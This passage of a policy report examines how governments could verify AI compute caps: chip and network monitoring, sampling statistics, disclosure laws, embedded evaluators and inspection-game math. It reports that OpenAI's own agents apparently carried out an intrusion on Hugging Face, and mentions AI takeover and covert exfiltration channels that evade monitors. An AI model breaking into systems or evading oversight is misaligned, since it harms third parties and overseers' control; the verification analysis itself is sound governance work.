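The most precise evidence could come from the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job it runs. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it, so a verifier could test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot project with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

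Between rivals, though, the evidence would come from the same chips whose use is in question. China would have to believe that the United States had not arranged for Nvidia's chips to produce false records, and the United States would have the same worry about China and Huawei's chips. The owner also keeps the chips in its own buildings, where it has time to tamper with them.

Chips have a poor security record even when the attacker isn't a hostile government. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in 2024 in security technologies that it and AMD use. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

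Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A power meter does not have to compete on speed, so engineers can keep it simple. The two governments can agree on a design, watch the factory that makes it and take apart a random sample of the devices. If they find a flaw, they can replace the meter and keep the chip. But they have to accept less precise evidence, because they can only infer what the chip is doing from external measurements.

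The trusted cluster is harder to make trustworthy, because it has to repeat the company's work. A Chinese verifier at an American data centre might have to use Nvidia chips it distrusts, or ask the company to rewrite its code for Chinese chips. The verifier could also simulate an Nvidia chip on other hardware, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this multiplies the cost by about 10,000.

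### A design without shared chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, goes further and rejects any design that needs a processor both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and that the change would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

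Under this design, each side uses its own computers and checks the other's. The parts that both sides must trust contain no computer logic. One example is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which copies a light signal. The system would work as follows:

1. Taps on the cables into and out of a group of chips calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. A splitter gives the company a copy of what the taps send. The company recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps are not leaking anything else.
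3. The company keeps the original traffic. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the company loads the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre.
4. The company, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster in the room. All three repeat the declared work, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the taps in more detail. The taps are meant to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undeclared work out through the cables. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, uses a similar method to limit how much could get out. If permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts the outgoing data almost perfectly, little else can be hidden in that data.

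Monitoring what leaves a building is a good way to stop a company from secretly training a model there and taking it elsewhere. A cheater might avoid the cables by sending radio signals or varying the power supply. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep such hidden signals below kilobits per second, though not stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send out. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a drive. But the company could keep the model inside and send out only its answers. One kilobit per second is about 125 characters of text per second, which is enough to transmit computer code or military plans.

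Data centres that only answer users' requests would be the easiest to monitor. Cankaya would divide them into isolated groups of a few hundred chips, each with a monitored link to the outside. A group of 300 H100s would need 26 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so the division would prevent a run of that size unless many groups worked together over the monitored links. Dividing the chips would be much less effective against a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which one group could reach in a little over three months. Where a company has permission to train large models, thousands of chips need to exchange data at high speed, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or cope with its much faster internal connections.

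### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The number of checks needed therefore depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch, and hardly at all on the number of chips. In a country with a million declared H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 0.8 per cent of a year's chip-hours, and 380 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundredth of that share, so the verifier would need about 38,000 checks for the same chance.

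These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation and never raises a false alarm. If technical faults caused one in a thousand checks of honest parties to fail, 38,000 checks a year would produce about 38 false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. But if the verifier always accepted a fault as an excuse, cheaters would claim faults too. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults and agree in advance on how to investigate them, but has not worked out the procedure.

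A reader who commented on the online version of the paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, would start with cruder tests as an early warning system. Power readings, for example, can help to distinguish training from answering requests. Baker and colleagues consider such tests too coarse to settle any of their four claims. Both can be right, because a rough test can't prove that a company is complying, but it might be enough for inspectors to notice that a data centre meant for a chatbot has begun a large training run.

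### What employees could reveal

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their company's declarations in confidence, so that an engineer could notice if a model was missing from them. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence the employees.

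The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. Even 18 per cent may be an overestimate for a secret state project, which could choose loyal people and watch them closely.

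Baker and colleagues mention that if AI systems replace many of these employees, the systems could be trained to report violations, although a cheater could remove that behaviour. They also think more reliable lie detectors would make interviews work better, but they do not recommend developing such detectors because governments could abuse them.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Engineers have built many of the parts, though often for other purposes or on a small scale. Most of the examples below come from Cankaya's survey.

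| Part of the system | What people have built or tested | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Available on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, and the UK has tried the technology in a pilot | Enough security to withstand a hostile government |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and security agencies use them; Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt | A tested version whose hashes both sides can check |
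| Filters for hidden signals in network traffic | Researchers built one on a programmable network switch | A version in fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
| Exact re-running | Cankaya reproduced the results of a model with 4 billion parameters | Efficient software, and a demonstration on frontier models |
| Proof that a computer's memory is empty | The engineering company Amodo has done early experiments | A way to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's |
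| AI inspectors | A version of Claude classified work as training or answering requests from power, temperature and other readings | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| A sealed room that reveals only a verdict | Nuclear researchers built equipment that examines warheads and gives a yes-or-no answer | A version that can re-run AI work |

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They let a company prove that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the original work. In one test, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one AI chip.

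Cankaya thinks even proofs this slow could be useful, because the verifier needs only a sample. In Cankaya's example, a company has 200,000 chips and answers 17 billion requests a day. With 100 of the chips set aside for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules, though that could still be almost five million answers a day.

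The example also covers only answers from a fairly small model. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* describes a way to prove randomly chosen steps of a training run. It starts with pre-training "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word, because they have the simplest structure. Many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each word.

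No complete system appears to have been publicly tested by December 2026. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, says that Cankaya asked its author to stress that the design is a proposal and that many parts still need extensive work.

### How soon it could work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic forecast. It finds that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. One of its schemes needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and could use to analyse secret data.

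Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, gave no date, but they think a determined cheater could probably defeat both the chip features and the external devices until researchers solve the problems on their list. The list includes the forged checkpoints and the speed estimates, as well as working out from network data whether a cluster ran only the declared work, confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, and building server cases that nobody can secretly open. The two reports are compatible, because the serious effort in Harack and colleagues' forecast would have to include solving these problems.

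Cankaya aims for a much shorter timetable, with a system that takes weeks or months to install, uses parts already on sale and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the chips it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet tested these design goals. They also assume that a government will allow cameras, guards and inspectors from a rival's verification team into its data centres, and negotiating that access may take longer than installing the equipment.

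Chinese and Western scholars published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

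Dong is more confident. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of small computations, but proving a whole frontier training run is far harder than proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

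Funding has been small for a project of this size. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of external devices. A 2025 programme for hardware that could help enforce or verify AI rules was expected to add $2 million to $10 million, they found.

Interest has grown since then. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo works on verification hardware and would benefit from such support. Even if there is enough money, Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the devices, then having the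 best available experts try to break them, before manufacturing them in large numbers.

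## Whether developers' reports of training runs can be believed

Until monitoring equipment is working in data centres, most of what a government knows about a training run will come from the company that carried it out. The company's report can be wrong even if nobody lies, because engineers may disagree about which work to count and managers don't always know everything their chips were used for.

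### What the law requires

Governments have used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers must report, and most of what they ask for concerns safety.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What developers report | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, within two weeks | European Commission | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model |
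| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can sue, but there is no routine audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials |
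| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | None | Sources, scale and types of training data, labelling rules and how the algorithms work, on request | Regulators | Regulators |
| US executive order (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training activities, security measures and safety test results | Commerce Department | No outside auditor |

The European rule comes closest to what a compute cap would need. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer choose how to estimate its compute, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly estimated 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ without knowing that it had to notify the Commission. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP had the same margin, a developer could report 9 × 10²⁵ in good faith and be 17 per cent over the cap.

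The Commission can also ask how long the training took and how much energy it used, which gives it a rough test of the FLOP figure. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would use about 49 gigawatt-hours before cooling. A developer that reported 10²⁵ FLOP and 49 gigawatt-hours on the same chips would have to explain why it used about ten times the expected energy. But the developer supplies both figures, so the test catches careless reports more easily than deliberately false ones.

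A company could comply fully with California's law without telling anyone how many FLOPs its training run used. The law's FLOP threshold only determines whom it covers, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California had passed a second bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by the same year. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety plan will not necessarily check its compute.

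Besides reports on large training runs, the revoked US order required reports from anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The Commerce Department could have compared the runs that developers reported with the clusters available to carry them out. In 2024 it proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the rules were final.

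Bills in Congress would not restore the FLOP figure. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require companies to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They find that developers have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of information about AI research and development. They want companies to publish much more of it, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, but would legally require public disclosure only of how companies manage risk, not of the science behind their models.

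Lawmakers also disagree about what to count. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition covers the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore calculate two lawful totals for the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses in developing the final system, mainly to stop companies from leaving out the compute used to train a large model that then taught a smaller one. It also suggests that regulators consider applying rules to whole developers or families of models, since one piece of work may contribute to several products.

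### Estimating a run from outside

Outsiders can estimate a run from the model itself. For a language model, a common approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) used for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. A token is a word or part of one. For each token, a parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to improve it.

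DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s, which match the H100's peak speed. At that speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two figures agree if the chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak, which is plausible. An outsider who knew only the hours and assumed 40 per cent would have overestimated the compute by about 15 per cent.

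DeepSeek released the model's weights, so anyone can count its parameters. The numbers of training tokens and GPU hours come only from the company's own report, and if it had halved both, they would still have been consistent with each other. DeepSeek also said that its GPU hours left out earlier research and experiments, which the broader accounting rule would include.

For a closed model, an outsider usually has none of these numbers and starts by estimating how many chips the company has. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Its estimate for Anthropic, probably more than a million at the end of 2025, is less certain. It finds the chips of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory hard to separate from those of the rest of their parent companies.

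An estimate of a company's chip fleet gives an upper limit on how much training it could do, but the limit is very high. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could do about 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 2 per cent of that, so nobody could infer from the size of the fleet whether the run took place.

To estimate the compute used in a training run, an outsider has to guess how many chips it used, how fast they were, how well the software used them and how long the run lasted. Suppose each guess could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error is a factor of about 2.25. If all four are in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of about 5. Epoch AI expects the best estimates in its public database to be within a factor of about 3, the middle grade within about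 10, and the most speculative within about 30. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated to within a factor of 3, could look like anything from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could not tell from the estimate whether the developer had broken a cap of 10²⁶.

Cloud companies could reduce the uncertainty about developers' reports. Many developers rent their chips, so the data centre's owner has billing records and can often tell a large training run from everyday use without reading the customer's code. Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, so other companies hold fewer records of its training runs.

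There will also be more runs to estimate. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator might examine ten reports closely but would probably have to sample from 200.

### Reporting the whole fleet

The United Nations (2025) listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify already or in the near future. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, published a method for verifying both inside a company. The developer would account for all its chips, instead of describing one training run, in reports called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD).

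Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs something like verified disclosures of how developers allocate compute. An auditor would have to confirm the declared work and rule out hidden chips, as the inspectors would in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure.

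1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the hours, the type of chip and who started the job. A research entry also records the code and data, along with any other jobs or AI agents that it started. An entry for customer use records the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on it.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs. People and AI classifiers decide which ones helped to make models more capable. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.
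3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, the likely error and any discrepancy that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects that it says did not advance capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The logs would be incomplete because some customers' contracts forbid the company to store what those customers type. The auditor could see how much computing they used but could not read their conversations.

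Sorting the jobs is harder than logging them. Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that they cannot give a crisp definition. Their example shows how a company's figures might change if it agreed to slow down:

| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer use that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
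| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company under pressure would be tempted to move jobs from the first row to the fourth. The random sample is meant to discourage this. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in the fourth row belonged in the first, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the misplaced project from a description the company wrote.

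Dean and Larsen want the company to publish where false statements are punished, starting with the safety framework that California requires and moving later to financial filings. Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026) quotes the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission as promising action when companies' AI disclosures fall short. But he was concerned with what investors know about spending and profits, and a false compute figure might not mislead them about either. Dean and Larsen accept that executives might still lie, or that employees might hide work from them, but they think legal liability would at least give chief executives and boards a reason to check their own numbers.

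### What a 6 per cent error would allow

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their proposal is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because one would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. The proposal is weeks old, and no developer appears to have tested the figure. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

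Suppose the 6 per cent is a share of the whole fleet. A company with a million H100-equivalents could then have 60,000 doing work that the auditor had misjudged or missed. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete

60,000 × 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in 90 days, nearly twice a cap of 10²⁶. To rule out one such run in that time, the auditor would have to get the error down to about 3 per cent. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's, it would be about 2 per cent.

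The same error matters less for the policy that VCAD was designed for. Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities work to 15 per cent of a company's compute. A company that exploited the whole error could reach 21 per cent, which is over the limit but less than a third of the 66 per cent in their example. They estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems would rapidly improve their successors, by roughly a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to put stronger rules in place.

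An auditor could also look for a pattern across a series of reports. Unintentional errors should make the reported figures too high in some fortnights and too low in others, while a secret run would push the error in the same direction for weeks.

The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* in November that OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and had proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls when developers use better algorithms instead of more chips, an improvement that a FLOP count misses. But the developer would still report the figure and could leave a secret model out of the series.

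### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team from an outside body "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

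Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). By late November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun work, and he asked for a law that would require them.

In a separate inquiry, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already tested how much an outsider could learn. It spent about 11 weeks in the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind the latest gains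 were unreleased and had finished training between July and October. A regulator that waited for models to be released would have learned about these three late.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the speed-up, as of October, to help from AI itself. The finding shows that outsiders with good access can test a claim about compute. It also shows that a FLOP report might reveal little, because the company had doubled its pace without a matching change in how fast its training runs were growing.

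In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which its readers had no way to discover for themselves.

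Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could say that material had been removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

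His second reason is serious for anybody who wants AI development to slow down. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, and it has published unwelcome findings, which is evidence that it is. A rival government might not accept an American non-profit's word, just as Iraq did not accept that UN inspection teams were neutral.

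### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from AI companies, but KSL notes that the companies give it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. Stan put the cost of the tokens for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion at $400,000, which OpenAI paid. An evaluator with such costs would struggle to investigate a company that refused to help. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly says that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models.

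Auditors who do charge fees have a stronger reason to please the company. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the financial crash of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license AI auditors under the plans Scholl criticises. Penalties were too small and came too late to change the agencies' behaviour. He adds that accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

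The comparison is a good argument against letting a developer choose its own auditor, but a weaker one against auditing itself, because a regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. A developer then could not dismiss an auditor for finding hidden chips.

The Trump administration has left the choice to the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to CNA (2026), the White House announced these dates:

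| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from using digital systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

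None of these steps concerns compute. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might come across an unreported training run, but nobody has promised to give the auditor a list of chips or logs of what the chips did. The accord could still help a later compute rule, since companies would already have an outside auditor.

### Promises and records

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but pressure from competitors was already the main reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep the pledge. Anthropic could withdraw a voluntary commitment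 to embedded evaluators in the same way if circumstances changed.

Nine months later, Anthropic said it had slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also barred new models that advance the frontier from research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

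A step that requires sacrifice is better evidence of good faith than one that doesn't, but only if the developer really took it. The 14-day rule would be especially hard to check. According to Lifland, a verifier would need to know that none of the company's internal jobs was using the restricted model, and that nobody was bringing in research done through the public version. It would also need to account for all the company's chips. Amodei points to revenue and a commercial lead that Anthropic has given up in the past. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

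A developer's honest report can also be incomplete because the developer doesn't yet know what its systems have done. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI says it found on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. If so, an honest report from OpenAI on the 19th would have omitted one of the most serious things its computers had ever done. In OpenAI's favour, it later published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. But it was also late in notifying Australia of an intrusion, and late notices leave a verifier that depends on them less time to respond.

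These records differ from that of the Soviet government, which lied for years about its radar at Krasnoyarsk. They suggest that a verifier should expect companies to change their policies under competition and to learn of some problems after outsiders do. Checking the logs would help with both, since an auditor would not have to wait for the company to notice a problem or announce it.

### Developers that no outsider can check

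The Chinese government can look inside the country's AI companies, but foreigners can't see what it finds. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the Indian Express that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Some security checks happen before launch, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives outsiders no legal right to be present.

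The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public, and Zhao says that releasing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as offering a service either. A secret training run for the armed forces would be even harder for foreign inspectors to examine. If China reported such a run as civilian, or did not report it, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence.

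China would have its own reasons to doubt American reports. The United States has no national law requiring developers to disclose their training compute, and the evaluators inside Anthropic work under an agreement with the company. Amodei's plan for pacing also includes blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects China to judge such a plan by its effect on competition as well as safety.

A developer with less outside oversight can have training runs that are easier to estimate. DeepSeek released its weights and described its training data, so a foreign researcher can calculate the size of its run without access to the company. The same researcher could only guess at the size of Anthropic's three unreleased models, even though an American non-profit had spent weeks inside Anthropic.

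## How far trust can replace checking

A verifier that can't see inside a foreign laboratory could rely on the foreign government's record instead. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the government was to cheat in the first place, how good the remaining checks are and how much harm a secret breach would do.

### What a clean inspection leaves in doubt

Let p be the chance, before any check, that a party is cheating. Let d be the detection probability and f the false alarm rate. If an inspection finds nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the party is cheating anyway:

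q = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the party cheats and the inspectors miss it. The denominator adds to this the chance that the party is honest and the inspectors correctly find nothing.

Suppose two countries undergo the same inspection, which catches 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. This is a good inspection by Cold War standards. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that American intelligence agencies in 1979 used "high confidence" for detection probabilities of 90 to 100 per cent. The verifier trusts the first country and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is cheating, but distrusts the second and puts the chance at 50 per cent. If neither inspection raises an alarm, those chances fall to 0.55 per cent for the first country and 9.5 per cent for the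 second.

The inspection would need a detection probability of about 99.5 per cent to bring the distrusted country down to 0.55 per cent as well. It could miss one in 10 breaches by the trusted country, but only one in 190 by the distrusted one. If the verifier relies on independent random checks, about 2.3 times as many would be enough. But if the most likely breach is a hidden data centre that satellites can't recognise, more satellite pictures won't help, and the verifier needs a different source of evidence.

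### How much doubt to accept

Let B be the benefit to the verifier if the other party keeps the rule, and L the loss if the party secretly breaks it. Counting the outcome without an agreement as zero, staying in is worthwhile on average when (1 − q)B is greater than qL, or

q < B / (B + L)

The verifier can accept up to a 16.7 per cent chance of cheating on a minor rule, where a secret breach would do five times as much harm as compliance does good. The limit falls to about 1 per cent for an important rule, where the harm would be 100 times the benefit of compliance.

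| Party and rule | Chance of cheating after a clean inspection | Most the verifier can accept | Result | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, minor rule | 0.55% | 16.7% | Accept | None |
| Trusted, important rule | 0.55% | 1% | Accept | 82% |
| Distrusted, minor rule | 9.5% | 16.7% | Accept | 81% |
| Distrusted, important rule | 9.5% | 1% | Reject | 99% |

Only the distrusted party under the important rule fails. The last column also shows that trust can replace checking entirely when the party is credible and a breach would do little harm. Under the important rule, even the trusted party needs an inspection that catches about four in five breaches.

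The trusted party under the important rule needs almost the same inspection as the distrusted party under the minor one. The standard should therefore depend on both the stakes and the party's record, so the people who want to catch only significant breaches and those who want to judge a party by its record are each partly right. In this example the two factors matter almost equally, because the distrusted party's odds of cheating are 19 times higher and the important rule's stakes are 20 times higher.

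### The argument that reputation doesn't matter

A government that expects an inspection may decide not to cheat, but the calculation so far treats cheating as a fixed fact. Game theorists study this effect with inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether another player is obeying a rule that the player may want to break. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that induces the other player to obey.

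Suppose a party gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if the verifier catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if dP is greater than (1 − d)G, or

d > G / (G + P)

A detection probability of 25 per cent is enough if the penalty is three times the gain, but the verifier needs 75 per cent if the gain is three times the penalty. The formula doesn't include the party's reputation, so the 90 per cent inspection would deter the distrusted country as well as the trusted one, as long as neither could gain more than nine times what it stood to lose. Gan's 32 per cent threshold for deterring a secret AI advance comes from the same condition.

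The condition also implies that the mere possibility of detection deters violations only if the gain from a violation is tiny compared with the penalty. Dewey criticised the assumption, from the SALT years, that this mere possibility deters violations.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. If a wrongly accused party pays the same penalty as a guilty one, the condition becomes

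d > (G + fP) / (G + P)

If the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 25 to 29 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent raises it to 40 per cent.

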